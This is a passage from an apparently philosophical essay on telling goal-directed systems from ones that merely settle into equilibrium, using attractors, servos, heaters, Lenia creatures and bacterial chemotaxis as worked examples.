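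Negative feedback looks easier to derive. Let *e* be the lever's distance from "on". When *e* is small, the rule for the switch reduces to d*e*/d*t* = −2*e*, which has the same form as the steering rule for the torpedo. But the torpedo measures its error and acts on the measurement, while nothing in the switch measures the lever's position. The equation shows only that the error shrinks. Finding a Lyapunov function doesn't show that the system uses feedback either. Every stable fixed point that attracts its surroundings has such a function, provided *f* is reasonably smooth, so a quantity resembling an error always exists mathematically, whether or not any part of the system responds to it. Busseniers and colleagues use a wider definition, under which a loop of influences is negative feedback if it has an odd number of negative links. The bath then qualifies, because more water makes the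 drain run faster, which leaves less water. The derivation is much more plausible in this sense, but it no longer establishes control through error as Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow meant it.

These derivations don't depend on the system being far from equilibrium, so where they succeed, they apply equally to a marble in a bowl. The far-from-equilibrium condition is therefore a separate requirement meant to exclude the marble, and whether it does so is a further question. Describing goals as attractors also leaves out foresight. *A Matter of Time* (2026) points out that a system can compensate for perturbations and return to an attractor without any organisation of its own for anticipating them.

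### Goals in a reaction network

Busseniers and colleagues wanted to show how goals could arise in chemistry before life. Their model consists of reactions that turn some substances into others. In the simplest case, one reaction produces a substance *a* at a constant rate *k*₁ and another removes it at a rate *k*₂*a*. This gives the same equation as the bath, and they say its fixed point, *k*₁/*k*₂, "can be seen as a goal".

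They distinguish three kinds of perturbation, which helps with the problem of persistence. A state perturbation changes the amounts present, a process perturbation changes the reaction rates, and a structural perturbation adds or removes substances or reactions. Tipping 20 litres into the bath is a state perturbation, and the bath returns to 50 litres. Half-blocking the drain, so that only a tenth of the water leaves each minute, is a process perturbation, and the bath still moves towards an end state, but that state is now 100 litres.

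In another network, *a* turns into *b* and *b* turns back into *a*. If the two rates are equal and there are 30 units of each, adding 20 units of *a* leads to 40 units of each. Only the ratio returns to its earlier value, so a fair description of the goal would have to mention only the ratio.

The theory behind the model identifies "organisations", which are sets of substances that produce nothing outside the set and can replace everything they use up. The substances present at any fixed point form an organisation, but not every organisation corresponds to a fixed point. The theory also does not determine whether an organisation will reach a fixed point or survive a small perturbation, and an organisation can exist without being an attractor. In one example, a substance *a* copies itself with the help of a catalyst *c* and also decays. If the amount of *c* is exactly right, *a* stays at whatever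 level it has. With slightly more *c*, it grows without limit, and with slightly less, it dies out.

### Staying in a goal and returning to it

In *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, Butterfield (2012) describes a model in which time passes in steps and each individual has a goal state that depends on its own history and that of its environment. An individual jumps to a random state at each step until it enters its goal state, where "it stays forever", and its goal never changes afterwards. Butterfield concludes that these requirements encode the idea that a goal state is an attractor.

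By themselves, they describe only an absorbing state, one that a system never leaves once it is there. The middle position of the switch is an absorbing state, because a lever at exactly 0 stays there, but a lever near 0 moves away from it. Butterfield's individuals reach their goals because of his further proviso that the random jumps sometimes land on the goal. Suppose there are ten states, all equally likely at each jump, and that the goal stays the same. An individual then has a 10 per cent chance of success at each step, about 65 per cent within ten steps and over 99 per cent within 44. Since every state leads to the goal sooner or later, one could call the whole state space the goal's basin, although Butterfield mentions no basin. But none of the other nine states is nearer to the goal than the rest, so nothing in the model corresponds to getting closer.

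The model also has no disturbance that could move an individual out of its goal, so it can't represent recovery. Butterfield concedes that the model does not merit the names "control" or "feedback", and notes that he could have used a rule that reduces the difference from the goal. An earlier model in the same paper comes closer to an attractor in the full sense, because its "conforming" operation sends every state to the desired one in a single step.

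In *The ground of optimization* (2020), the AI safety researcher Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small target set of configurations from anywhere in a larger basin, and continues to do so despite perturbations along the way. Although Flint is defining optimization rather than goals, his definition includes a basin and recovery from disturbance, which Butterfield's requirements lack.

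The word "tends" is useful because most real systems are subject to chance. *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* observes that such systems generally have no strict attractors, since outside events can always push them out of any state. A large enough jolt will flip a light switch on a vibrating machine, so "on" is not strictly an attractor, even though the lever returns to it after thousands of smaller jolts. A definition in terms of tendencies can still cover this switch, but it does not pick out a unique target set. "On" by itself would qualify, and so would the range of positions from 0.5 to 2, since both are smaller than the basin and the lever tends towards both.

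### What the missile requires

Busseniers and colleagues illustrate negative feedback with a heat-seeking missile. It is the obvious example, but it fits the definition of an attractor badly.

No position of the missile is an attractor, because the place it is heading for moves with the target. The attractor is the set of states in which the predicted miss *z* is zero. Since *z* depends on both the missile and the target, the state space must include both. Adding the target is harmless, but it means that if the goal is an attractor, it belongs to the missile and target together, whereas we would ordinarily say that only the missile has a goal.

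The missile's rule also depends on the time, which *f* is not supposed to do. With *N* = 3, a predicted miss of 10 m calls for a sideways acceleration of 0.3 m/s² when ten seconds remain and 30 m/s² when one second remains. We can add the remaining time *t* to the state, but then the system has no fixed points, because *t* is always falling. A better remedy is to change the clock. Let τ = ln(*t*₀/*t*), so that one unit of τ passes whenever the remaining time shrinks by a factor of about 2.7. The rule for the predicted miss, d*z*/d*s* = −*Nz*/*t*, then becomes

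d*z*/dτ = −*Nz*.

This has the right form, and *z* = 0 is an attractor. But τ grows without limit as *t* approaches zero, so no finite value of τ corresponds to the collision. A real missile's flight covers only a few units of τ. If its fins take 0.2 seconds to respond, the formula is unreliable for the last 0.2 seconds, and τ increases by less than four units between 10 seconds and 0.2 seconds before the collision.

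The basin also depends on how much time is left. Because there is a limit to how sharply the missile can turn, the basin narrows as the missile approaches the target and closes at impact. The missile can correct a 50 m error with two seconds left, but not with one.

A worse problem is that the missile's flight ends. An attractor is defined by long-run behavior, and in the long run the missile becomes wreckage on the ground whether it hits or misses. Taken literally, the definition makes this final state the attractor and puts hits and misses in the same basin of attraction.

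We could stop the model at impact and treat impact as an absorbing state, as Butterfield might, but then the missile would "stay" in its goal only because the model ends there, and a miss would be just as permanent. It is better to require attraction only over a limited period, not in the long run. Barandiaran and Rama's "transient attractors" suggest something like this. We could say that a collision course attracts the missile from ten seconds to one second before impact, because every predicted miss within the missile's limits shrinks by a large factor in that time. The factor is 1,000 if the missile never has to turn at its limit.

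One drawback of this adjustment is that, over a limited period, whether a system has approached a condition can depend on what we measure. A missile is on a collision course when its predicted miss is zero, or equivalently when the target's bearing has stopped drifting. Suppose *N* is only 1.5. Between ten seconds and one second before impact, a predicted miss of 100 m falls to about 3 m, while the bearing comes to drift about three times as fast. The missile has moved much closer to a collision course if we measure the predicted miss, but further from one if we measure the drift. (With *N* = 3, both quantities fall.) The adjusted claim must therefore specify a period, a range of starting errors and a quantity to measure. With all that specified, the word "attractor" seems to add little to the results of a careful disturbance test.

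### Creatures in Lenia

Lenia suits the attractor account much better, because nothing forces a run to end and an experimenter can repeat a run exactly. Lenia is a continuous cellular automaton, a computer model in which each cell of a grid holds a number between 0 and 1. At each step, the program raises or lowers each cell's number based on a weighted average of the cells around it. Under some rules, certain patterns, which researchers call creatures, keep their shape as they glide across the grid.

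Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, disturbed four such creatures by withholding information. They marked parts of the grid as blind regions, left the cells there out of every average, and gave the visible cells more weight to compensate. They then ran each creature for 2,000 steps at a time in ten environments with different blind regions, starting in the centre and facing each of 360 directions.

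To measure recovery, they needed a way to recognize a creature regardless of its position or orientation. They sorted its non-zero cell values by size and compared the list with a typical one for that creature. They used snapshots of undisturbed creatures to measure how much the list normally varies. A disturbed creature counted as recovered once its average difference from the typical list, over five successive steps, fell within that normal range. It counted as dead if almost nothing of it was left, and as not recovered if it had spread chaotically across the grid or turned into another pattern. They report that the measure reliably separates the outcomes they wanted to distinguish, although it ignores how the values are arranged, so two different shapes could get the same score.

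Three of the four creatures tended to turn away from blind regions or travel along their edges, although nobody had designed them to do so. The fourth died on meeting them. The paper calls this avoidance "agnosiophobia", fear of the unknown. A further test placed a single blind patch, three cells by three, at each point of each creature's body in turn. A patch on either flank made a creature turn away from that side. Large turns happened only when the creature recovered slowly and its shape became badly distorted, though many slow recoveries produced hardly any turn. The points that produced large turns lay next to points where a patch killed the creature or changed it permanently.

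Cool and colleagues explain this with attractors and basins. A creature's attractor is the set of all states in which it has its normal shape, whatever its position and heading. When something disturbs it, it returns to its shape but not necessarily to its old heading, much as the clock returns to its swing without making up the lost time. They call this "partial equifinality". They interpret the slow, distorted recoveries as paths that pass close to the edge of the basin. The heading changes most on these paths.

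On their account, basin geometry explains how a creature can turn and why one creature fails to. The creature that died could face any direction, like the others, but blind patches rarely made it turn, and a patch almost anywhere along its front killed it. The geometry does not explain why the others turned away from the blind regions rather than towards them. The researchers treat the direction of turning as a fixed property of each creature that could have been different. They also cannot predict from Lenia's rules alone which creatures will avoid blind regions. They could not map a whole basin because there are far too many states, and they tested only four creatures with one type of disturbance.

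The maps of the creatures' bodies are also less direct evidence about basins than they look. While a blind patch affects a creature, it changes the rule that nearby cells follow as well as the creature's state. Recovery depends on the original dynamics, and so on the original basin, only once the creature is clear of the patch. When a patch kills a creature, the experiment does not show whether the patch pushed it out of the basin or whether no such creature could have survived under the altered rule for that long.

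One suggestion is that a Lenia creature's goal is "perhaps" to persist as a recognisable pattern. Under Heylighen's account, the creature would have no goal, because Lenia has no obvious equivalent of energy and so cannot be far from equilibrium. Cool and colleagues prefer to place creatures, people and balls in bowls on one scale, according to the complexity of their attractors and basins. They leave open whether basin geometry alone could provide this scale.

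## Telling goal-directed systems from systems that merely settle

A marble knocked up the side of a bowl rolls back to the bottom. It is plastic because it returns from any direction, and persistent because it returns after each new knock. A damped pendulum, which friction brings to rest, also returns to its resting position after gusts of wind push it. Both systems would pass a disturbance test and both have attractors, yet almost nobody thinks either has a goal. Bedau's "equilibrium problem" is to find a condition that excludes such systems. Nagel conceded that nearly every process that restores an equilibrium is persistent and plastic.

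The condition can't exclude everything that returns to a steady state, because the system that keeps a mammal's blood at about 90 per cent water does that too, and Bedau counts it as goal-directed. His equilibrium systems also include a frictionless pendulum, whose steady state is an endless swing. This case is easy to exclude because a push can leave the pendulum swinging more widely for ever, so it never returns to its earlier swing. The damped pendulum and the marble are harder to exclude.

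### A spring and a servo with the same equation

A machine built for control can move exactly as a passive one does. For example, a 2 kg block on a level, nearly frictionless rail could be attached to a wall by a spring and a damper (a piston in oil, like a car's shock absorber). A second version has no spring. Instead, a sensor measures the block's distance from a mark, and a motor pushes the block back with a force that depends on that distance and how fast it is changing. This second device is a position servo, the kind of mechanism that holds a robot's arm at a set angle.

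Let *x* be the block's distance from its resting place in metres, and let *F* be any outside push in newtons. Suppose the spring pulls with 8 newtons for each metre of *x*, the damper resists with 8 newtons for each metre per second, and an engineer gives the motor the same two numbers. Both blocks then obey

2 d²*x*/d*t*² + 8 d*x*/d*t* + 8*x* = *F*.

If either block is pulled 10 cm aside and released, it is 4.1 cm from its resting place after one second and 0.9 cm after two. Under a steady push of 0.4 newtons, either block settles 5 cm from that place. As long as the motor stays within its limits and responds without delay, the equation covers every possible push, so an investigator who only pushes the blocks and records *x* cannot tell which is which.

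Motion alone can sometimes distinguish a servo from a spring, although a servo can also move exactly as a spring does. If the engineer makes the motor's force also depend on the accumulated past error, the block gradually returns all the way to its mark against a steady push, while the sprung block stays 5 cm off.

An investigator can tell the two blocks apart only by interfering with something other than *x*. The simplest way is to cut the power. The sprung block will still return, but the servo's block will stay wherever someone puts it.

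Blocking the sensor is more informative. If its reading sticks at zero, the motor does nothing, even with the power on. If the reading sticks at 5 cm, the motor pushes with a constant 0.4 newtons and drives the block past the mark to the end of the rail. The motor responds to the reading, and the block's real position matters only because it normally determines that reading. The same test can't be run on the spring because it has no sensor.

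Changing the reference value does not by itself distinguish the servo from the sprung block. If we turn the servo's dial to 20 cm, the block moves there and returns there after later pushes. We can also move the sprung block's resting place by moving the wall. The two cases differ in where the energy comes from. Someone who shifts the wall by 20 cm, faster than the block can follow, puts 0.16 joules into the spring, and this energy moves the block. Turning the dial only changes a signal, and the motor's supply provides the energy.

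Heylighen and Joslyn (2001), in *Cybernetics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, define control as maintaining a goal by "active compensation of perturbations". On Principia Cybernetica Web, they write that a stable system returns to equilibrium without doing any work, while a goal-directed system has to intervene to reach a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium. Strictly speaking, the spring does 0.04 joules of work in bringing the block back from 10 cm, but that energy came from whoever pulled the block aside, and the same is true of the marble. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow would have called both passive, so the question of purpose does not arise for either in their classification.

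### Nagel's independence condition and Bedau's six versions

Nagel tried to distinguish goal-directed systems from those that merely settle by requiring that the variables governing a goal-directed system be "orthogonal", or independent. Within certain limits, the value of one variable must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. In a simple pendulum, the position of the bob (the weight on the end) determines the force that pulls it back, so position and force are not independent. It is unclear which variables Nagel had in mind, and Bedau considers six possibilities, S1 to S6.

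S1 requires at least two independent variables to govern the system, which excludes an ideal pendulum and an ideal marble in a bowl. Bedau replies with a pendulum whose bob hangs from a rubber band, which changes length with the local temperature, and another that hangs from a balloon, so that gravity on the bob varies with altitude. Each has a second independent variable but no goal. Gravity is only about 0.3 per cent weaker at 10 km than at sea level, and it is hard to believe that having a goal could depend on so small a difference. Bedau also points out that most real pendulums satisfy S1 anyway, since factors such as air resistance vary independently of gravity.

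S2 requires at least two independent restoring forces. The kidneys and muscles provide two for the blood, while the rubber and balloon pendulums have only gravity. A pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath is a counterexample, because gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back to the middle. The bob's position fixes both pulls, so a strict reading of independence in Nagel's sense could exclude this pendulum. That reading would also exclude the blood, because its concentration of water fixes what the kidneys and muscles do. S2 also excludes the servo, which has only one motor.

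S3 adds that the restoring variables must be coordinated. Gravity and magnetism are not, so the magnetic pendulum fails the test. Bedau objects that the kidneys and muscles fail too, since they respond only to the concentration of water, not to each other. This objection is weaker because it depends on his simplified physiology. In a real mammal, brain cells that respond to the blood's concentration affect both thirst and the release of a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water. That looks like coordination through a shared sensor. But if sharing a cause is enough, the two pulls on the steel bob are coordinated too, because the bob's position affects both. S3 therefore needs an account of what distinguishes a shared sensor from other shared causes.

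S4 requires the deflecting variables to be independent of the restoring ones. This excludes every pendulum considered so far, but it also excludes nearly everything that is goal-directed, because a system compensates well when its restoring forces match the disturbance. This objection is decisive, and Nagel accepted that he had to answer it after the philosopher Andrew Woodfield pressed him.

His answer, S5, is that the deflecting and restoring variables must be independent apart from the balance that the system itself brings about. His example is the Watt governor, in which a steam engine spins a pair of weighted arms. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. When the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. The connection between them therefore comes from how someone assembled the machine, and no law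 of nature alone guarantees it.

Bedau replies that we can dismantle a bowl too. If we shatter it or slice off its sides, the marble no longer returns, so the marble's balance also depended on the system's structure. This refutes S5 as Nagel worded it, but the two cases are not quite parallel. A disconnected governor still works. If someone spun it with a second engine and connected it to the first engine's valve, it would close the valve at the wrong times. The broken bowl cannot push the marble the wrong way in response to a false position, because it no longer pushes the marble back at all. Nagel seems to have come close to a real difference without stating it.

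S6 requires that the causal connection between deflection and restoration not be "simple and direct". Bedau answers with a monster. A steel bob hangs on a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet, and this whole pendulum hangs from the bob of a second one. The whole apparatus is in a gravity-free chamber. A distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge sets the temperature, and so the length of the band. (A balloon has no lift without gravity, but never mind.)

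The monster is a less convincing counterexample than the simpler pendulums. The waterfall and the traffic affect the magnet's strength and the band's length, but they are not links between the bob's displacement and its return. That connection is still mostly a magnet pulling on steel, about as direct as before. A better counterexample would make the connection itself complex. Suppose the displaced bob turns a train of gears, which works a series of levers, which stretches a spring in the next room, which pulls the bob back. The connection is now long and complicated, but the whole system is still just an elaborate spring.

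### Adding a measured error

None of these pendulums has a counterpart to the servo's sensor. The mechanism in the gravity-free chamber responds to traffic on a bridge, not to how far the bob has moved. So suppose we also require that an error signal control the restoring action. Then some part of the system must vary with the deviation, its state must determine how much energy another source supplies, and it must be able to register the deviation incorrectly while the rest of the system keeps working.

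Requiring an error signal excludes the marble and all of Bedau's pendulums, and it keeps the servo, the missile, the governor and the blood. But of the six versions, only S5 is still useful once this requirement is added. S1 and S6 add nothing to it, S2 and S3 still exclude a servo with one motor, and S4 still excludes any servo that works. S5 is useful because we can now say what it means for the system itself to bring about the balance, which is that the balance depends on a link that someone could cut or falsify without destroying the parts at either end.

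The last clause of the requirement matters because some natural processes use their own energy to correct themselves. If fusion in the sun's core speeds up, the core expands and cools, and fusion slows down again. The sun fails the requirement because it has no part that registers the change and could register it wrongly while everything else carried on. Cells often meet the requirement. In many bacteria, the end product of a chain of reactions attaches to the first enzyme in the chain and slows it down. In some mutants, the enzyme still works but no longer responds to the product, so its sensor is in effect blocked and the cell makes far more of the product than it needs.

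Bedau says in a note that theories based on internal feedback face analogous difficulties. But a counterexample to those theories would have to be something like a pendulum with its own sensor and motor, and it is much less obvious that this has no goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues would have said that it has one. Bedau himself thinks the marble has no goal because its return to the bottom has no value for anyone. That objection also applies to machines that control something useless, so it goes beyond the problem of telling control from settling.

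Under this requirement, an investigator cannot always recognise goals by behaviour alone. The two blocks on their rails move identically, so the investigator needs access to the sensor or the power supply to tell them apart.

### Does being far from equilibrium help?

Heylighen excludes the marble by requiring a goal to be a far-from-equilibrium attractor. Cool and colleagues quote his reason, which is that a ball returning to the bottom of a bowl does not show "what we would intuitively see as goal-directedness". That is a good reason to add a condition, but it doesn't show that being far from equilibrium is the right one.

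According to *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017), a goal-directed system gets from many possible initial states to its goal, so its entropy (a measure of how many states it might be in) must fall, and it therefore needs a metabolism in a broad sense, even if it is not alive. The paper is right that the system's entropy falls. If a system is equally likely to start in any of 1,000 states and always ends in the same one, its entropy falls by about 10 bits. But the entropy of a marble in a bowl also falls, because the marble might start anywhere on the side and ends at the bottom. Meanwhile, friction turns the marble's energy into heat, which raises the entropy of the bowl and the air. A system's entropy can therefore fall as long as entropy rises elsewhere, and friction is enough to raise it.

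*Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014) argues that ascribing desires to a system in equilibrium is of little use, because the only desire we could ascribe is to stay as it is, which predicts very little. It counts a frictionless oscillation as an equilibrium too, and concludes that a system with beliefs and desires must be nonlinear, dissipative and out of equilibrium. (In a linear system, doubling the disturbance doubles the response.) These are meant only as necessary conditions, and they would make a poor test for goals. A damped pendulum on a wide swing would pass, since it is nonlinear, dissipates energy and is out of equilibrium until it stops, while the servo on its rail would fail because it is linear.

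Heylighen's condition excludes the marble, which needs no flow of energy to stay at the bottom, but it admits candle flames and whirlpools. A candle flame leans in a draught, recovers its shape, and lasts only as long as wax keeps reaching it. A whirlpool in a draining bath lasts only while water flows in. Requiring more resilience than these have would not exclude a bath with its tap running and its plug out, which returns to 50 litres from empty or from 100 litres and has an attractor far from equilibrium. The bath is therefore as good a counterexample to this condition as the marble is to the disturbance test.

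Busseniers and colleagues would add that the system must choose its direction, or at least appear to, rather than have an outside cause impose it. A leaf blown by the wind therefore has no goal. They look for this in circular causality, where a system's output feeds back into its input. That might exclude the bath, because its tap runs at the same rate regardless of the water in it. But a candle flame is also circular, since it melts the wax that feeds it.

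The condition may also exclude too much. Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023), in *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, give the example of stirring coffee to dissolve the sugar. The person stirring is far from equilibrium, but the goal state is an equilibrium that the sugar would eventually have reached without stirring. The example also counts against Heylighen and Joslyn's idea that a goal would not be an equilibrium without intervention. For Deacon and García-Valdecasas, stirring is end-directed because someone does work to change what would otherwise happen, in this case how quickly the sugar dissolves.

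### Processes that run themselves down

Deacon and García-Valdecasas distinguish terminal processes from target-directed ones. A terminal process continues until some quantity reaches a maximum or minimum and can change no further in that direction. A thrown object falls until it reaches the ground, two magnets move together until they touch, and frozen food thaws until it is as warm as the room. The marble's motion is clearly a terminal process. A target-directed process develops towards a value that is stable because of the system's internal organisation, and that is not simply the point where no further change is possible.

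Their account improves on Heylighen's condition by also counting flames and whirlpools among the terminal processes. Such processes organise themselves but do nothing to preserve the outside conditions they depend on. A candle flame, for example, uses up its candle. García-Valdecasas (2021) argues more strongly, in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, that every self-organised system maximises the flow of energy or material through it and so undermines the conditions it needs. Physicists dispute whether there is a general principle of maximum flow, but the weaker claim doesn't depend on one.

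However, a system that uses up its supplies may still have goals. Yeast in grape juice consumes the sugar and eventually poisons itself with alcohol, and nobody concludes from this that yeast cells merely settle. The important part of the proposal is what stops a process from running to its end. Deacon and García-Valdecasas describe two self-organising processes that restrain each other because the waste of one is an ingredient of the other. In Deacon's usual example, a hypothetical molecular system called an autogen, certain molecules speed up one another's production and give off a by-product that assembles into a shell. The shell closes around them and halts the reactions before the ingredients run out. If the shell breaks open, the reactions start again and rebuild it.

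This criterion does separate the autogen from the flame. It also conflicts with the far-from-equilibrium condition, because nothing reacts inside an autogen while its shell is whole, and the autogen needs no flow of energy to stay that way. As a solution to the equilibrium problem, though, the criterion oddly excludes torpedoes, which have no organisation that prevents their own termination and succeed by blowing themselves up. Deacon and García-Valdecasas describe a thermostat as end-directed towards its set value, so they evidently want to explain more than the difference between a thermostat and a marble. García-Valdecasas makes this explicit by requiring an individual that benefits from the process.

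### Detours and foresight

Perhaps the marble fails to qualify as goal-directed because it can only roll downhill. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* treats getting round obstacles as a hallmark of intelligent behaviour, especially when this means temporarily moving further from the goal to get closer later. A cat on the wrong side of a glass door may walk away from its food to reach it through another room, whereas a marble in a dent halfway down a slope stays there.

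This is a useful behavioural test, but its result depends on how we measure distance. In a straight line, the cat gets further from its food even as its remaining walk gets shorter, and a river gets further from the sea when it bends inland. If we measure the river by height instead, it never moves away from its target, but then we should measure the cat by its remaining walk, and it never does either. Checking whether a system finds new detours when the old ones are blocked doesn't separate the cat from the river, because a dammed river fills up until it spills round the side. The servo fails the test completely because it can only push straight towards its target.

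Beni and Friston (2024) look at foresight directly in *Carving teleology at its joints*. They use the free energy principle, which describes a self-maintaining system as if it had a generative model, a set of probabilities linking hidden causes in the world to what the system observes. An observation's surprisal is −ln *p*, where *p* is its probability under the model, so a probability of 0.5 gives a surprisal of about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Free energy is never less than surprisal, so keeping free energy low also keeps surprisal low.

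Some systems minimise free energy only from moment to moment. Others have models with temporal depth, which cover what would happen under different actions, so they can also minimise the free energy they expect in the future. Beni and Friston use this depth to distinguish kinds of goal-directedness. People, unlike the weather, can have goals in the full sense because they can intend a future state that may never come about.

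The distinction is sensible, but it doesn't solve the equilibrium problem. The servo compares its position with a mark and doesn't evaluate alternatives, so it has no more temporal depth than the spring. The homing missile has no more either, because it only responds to a drifting bearing. Beni and Friston accept this. They class simple feedback control among the rudimentary forms of goal-directedness, and they find Nagel's worrying result, that every process restoring an equilibrium would count as goal-directed, "quite congenial" as a basic notion to build on.

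### Accepting the marble

One reply to the equilibrium problem is to accept that the marble is goal-directed, though only minimally, and that people are much more so. Cool and colleagues take this view, placing balls, Lenia creatures and people on a single scale. A scale removes the need to find a sharp boundary and can include unfamiliar systems.

Nagel objected that a concept that applies to nearly every process distinguishes nothing and is therefore superfluous. This holds for concepts that a thing either satisfies or doesn't, but not for quantities. Mass is a useful concept even though every object around us has it, because objects have different amounts. If goal-directedness also comes in degrees, it can apply to everything and still be useful for distinguishing systems.

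But then its defenders need a scale of goal-directedness, and the obvious ones give strange results. If the scale is the range of disturbances a system survives, a marble in a bowl the size of a valley scores highly, because it comes back from hundreds of metres away. The complexity of attractors and basins, which Cool and colleagues favour, works little better. A steel bob hung over three magnets, as in a common desk toy, can come to rest near any of them, and the three basins are so finely interwoven that a tiny change in the starting point can change where the bob ends up. A thermostat has one attractor and a very simple basin, so the toy would count as more goal-directed than the thermostat.

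Counting every equilibrium system as goal-directed also misdescribes broken systems. Bedau points out that a defective system would be directed to the wrong goal, because it is now persistent and plastic in reaching the wrong state. If a thermostat's switch jams and the heating stays on, the room may settle at 35 degrees and return there whenever someone briefly opens a window. On this view, 35 degrees has become the goal, whereas we would normally say that the thermostat is failing to keep the room at 20.

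Goal-directedness can come in degrees without the marble having any, just as objects carry more or less electric charge and many carry none. Wallenmaier's measure of self-regulation works roughly like this, because it counts only the variety that passes from a disturbance through a controller, and a marble in a bowl has no controller.

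## Deciding which state, if any, is the goal

The thermostat with the jammed switch settles at the wrong temperature because it is broken. But even a working system controlled by an error signal may settle in a state other than the one it is directed towards.

### A heater that settles below its setting

Some heaters give out heat in proportion to the error, so their output falls smoothly as the room warms. Suppose the dial of one stands at 20 °C. If *T* is the temperature of the room and *T*ₒᵤₜ the temperature outside, then

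*C* d*T*/d*t* = *K*(20 − *T*) − *h*(*T* − *T*ₒᵤₜ).

Here *C* is the heat needed to warm the room by one degree, *K* is the heater's output per degree of error, and *h* is the heat lost per degree of difference between inside and outside. Let *K* be 400 and *h* be 100 watts per degree. The room stops warming when the heater's output equals the loss, which happens at *T* = 16 + 0.2*T*ₒᵤₜ.

When it is 0 °C outside, the room settles at 16 °C. The room is then 4 degrees below the heater's reference value, and the heater gives out 1,600 watts, which equals the heat escaping. When it is 10 °C outside, the room settles at 18 °C, with 800 watts going in and 800 escaping. The reference value is 20 °C on both days.

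This heater produces heat only while there is an error, so it can offset a lasting heat loss only if the error also lasts. It still compensates, because a ten-degree rise outside eventually warms the room by two degrees instead of the ten it would without the heater. A larger *K* reduces the error but never eliminates it. With *K* at 1,900 watts per degree, the room would settle at 19 °C on the freezing day.

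20 °C is a better candidate for the goal than 16 °C, because it stays the same in all weathers and explains why the room settles at 16 °C on one day and 18 °C on another. An investigator who briefly opens a window several times on the first day will see the room return to 16 °C each time, and may conclude that 16 °C is the goal.

The investigator could find the 20 °C setting without looking at the dial. The heater gives out 1,600 watts at 16 °C and 800 watts at 18 °C, and a straight line through these two points reaches zero at 20 °C. But 400(20 − *T*) equals 1,600 + 400(16 − *T*), so a heater that compared the room with 16 °C and added a constant 1,600 watts would behave identically in all weather. The investigator would have to open the casing to choose between these descriptions.

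Integral control removes the gap by responding to accumulated past error, as the servo did to bring its block back to its mark. It adds a second term, *J*, to the heater's output, proportional to that accumulated error. *J* stops changing only when the error is zero, so the room can settle only at 20 °C. On the freezing day, *J* ends up supplying all 2,000 watts that a room at 20 °C loses. The attractor now matches the reference value, provided the heater is powerful enough. If it can produce only 1,500 watts, the room settles at 15 °C.

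### Bacteria that return to their old tumbling rate

Living cells use integral control too. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level* explains how the amount of a molecule can serve as the running total. The output affects how fast the cell makes the molecule, while the cell breaks it down at a fixed rate, regardless of how much there is.

The best-known case is the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which swims in fairly straight runs, with occasional tumbles that leave it facing a new direction. When the concentration of an attractant such as aspartate rises, the cell tumbles less often, so its runs last longer. If the concentration then stays at its new level, the cell gradually goes back to tumbling as often as before. Biologists call this exact or precise adaptation. Without it, the cell would be "blind" to local differences in concentration,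 according to the course text *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*. Adaptation takes about ten minutes after a dose of 1 millimole of aspartate per litre, and a few seconds after a very small change, according to *The Role of Adaptation in Bacterial Speed Races*.

Active receptors make the cell tumble, and attractant makes them less active. An enzyme called CheR attaches methyl groups to the receptors, which raises their activity again, and another enzyme, CheB, removes them. In a simplified version of the mechanism, CheR adds methyl groups at a constant rate *r*, while CheB removes them only from active receptors, at a rate *ba*, where *a* is the receptors' activity. The number of methyl groups, *m*, then changes at the rate

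d*m*/d*t* = *r* − *ba*.

It stops changing only when *a* = *r*/*b*, a value that does not depend on the concentration of attractant. The methyl groups correspond to *J* in the heater, and *r*/*b* corresponds to the reference value.

If this is right, changing the amounts of the enzymes should change the cell's steady activity, but the cell should still return to that activity after a dose of attractant. Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999) varied the concentrations of the network's proteins and measured how the cells adapted to attractant. The cells' steady behaviour and the time they took to adapt varied strongly with the protein concentrations, but the precision of adaptation did not. So if one group of cells normally tumbles twice as often as another, each group returns to its own rate after a dose of attractant. The result fits the mechanism Barkai and Leibler had proposed in *Robustness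 in simple biochemical networks* (1997), in which precision comes from how the network is connected and not from finely adjusted quantities.

More detailed models give similar results. *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli* (Hansen, Endres and Wingreen, 2008) presents a model in which an enzyme attached to one receptor acts on a neighbourhood of five to seven receptor pairs, and adaptation remains precise over several orders of magnitude of concentration. *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* compares *E. coli* with another bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*, whose network has two extra feedback loops. Its model predicts that these loops also hold the steady level of the signal constant when the amounts of CheR and CheB change. However, real cells don't adapt precisely to everything. Serine is a well-known exception. The cell responds to it more like the simple heater, in that a lasting stimulus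 leaves a lasting error.

Even where adaptation is exact, it would be odd to say that the bacterium's goal is to tumble at a certain rate. The steady rate keeps the cell sensitive to further changes, which helps it swim towards food. If the bacterium has a goal, reaching food is a better candidate. An attractor can therefore match a reference value perfectly and still be only a means to something else.

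### Death, faults and finished errands

Whatever state a mouse starts in, it eventually dies and stays dead. Death is therefore an attractor whose basin includes every state of a living mouse. Barandiaran and Rama point out that if goals were simply attractors, the primary goal of a living agent would be to die. They add that no agent could fail, because whatever state it ended in would count as its goal. They assume that every end state is an attractor, which isn't quite true, since a light switch can in principle rest in its unstable middle position. The objection still holds, because many failures do end in attractors.

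Heylighen's far-from-equilibrium condition rules out death as a goal, because a corpse needs no flow of energy to stay dead, but it doesn't rule out the states that faulty regulators maintain. Suppose the heater with integral control is set to 20 °C and its sensor reads 3 degrees too low. It will hold the room at 23 °C whatever the weather, using energy continuously and responding to a measured error. If we identify the goal with the reference value, we can explain the failure: the heater is holding the sensor reading at 20 °C, not the room. But if the fault is in the dial, so that the reference value is 23 °C when the dial shows 20, the attractor and the reference value are both 23 °C. We can then call this a failure only by using a standard outside the control system, such as what the heater is for.

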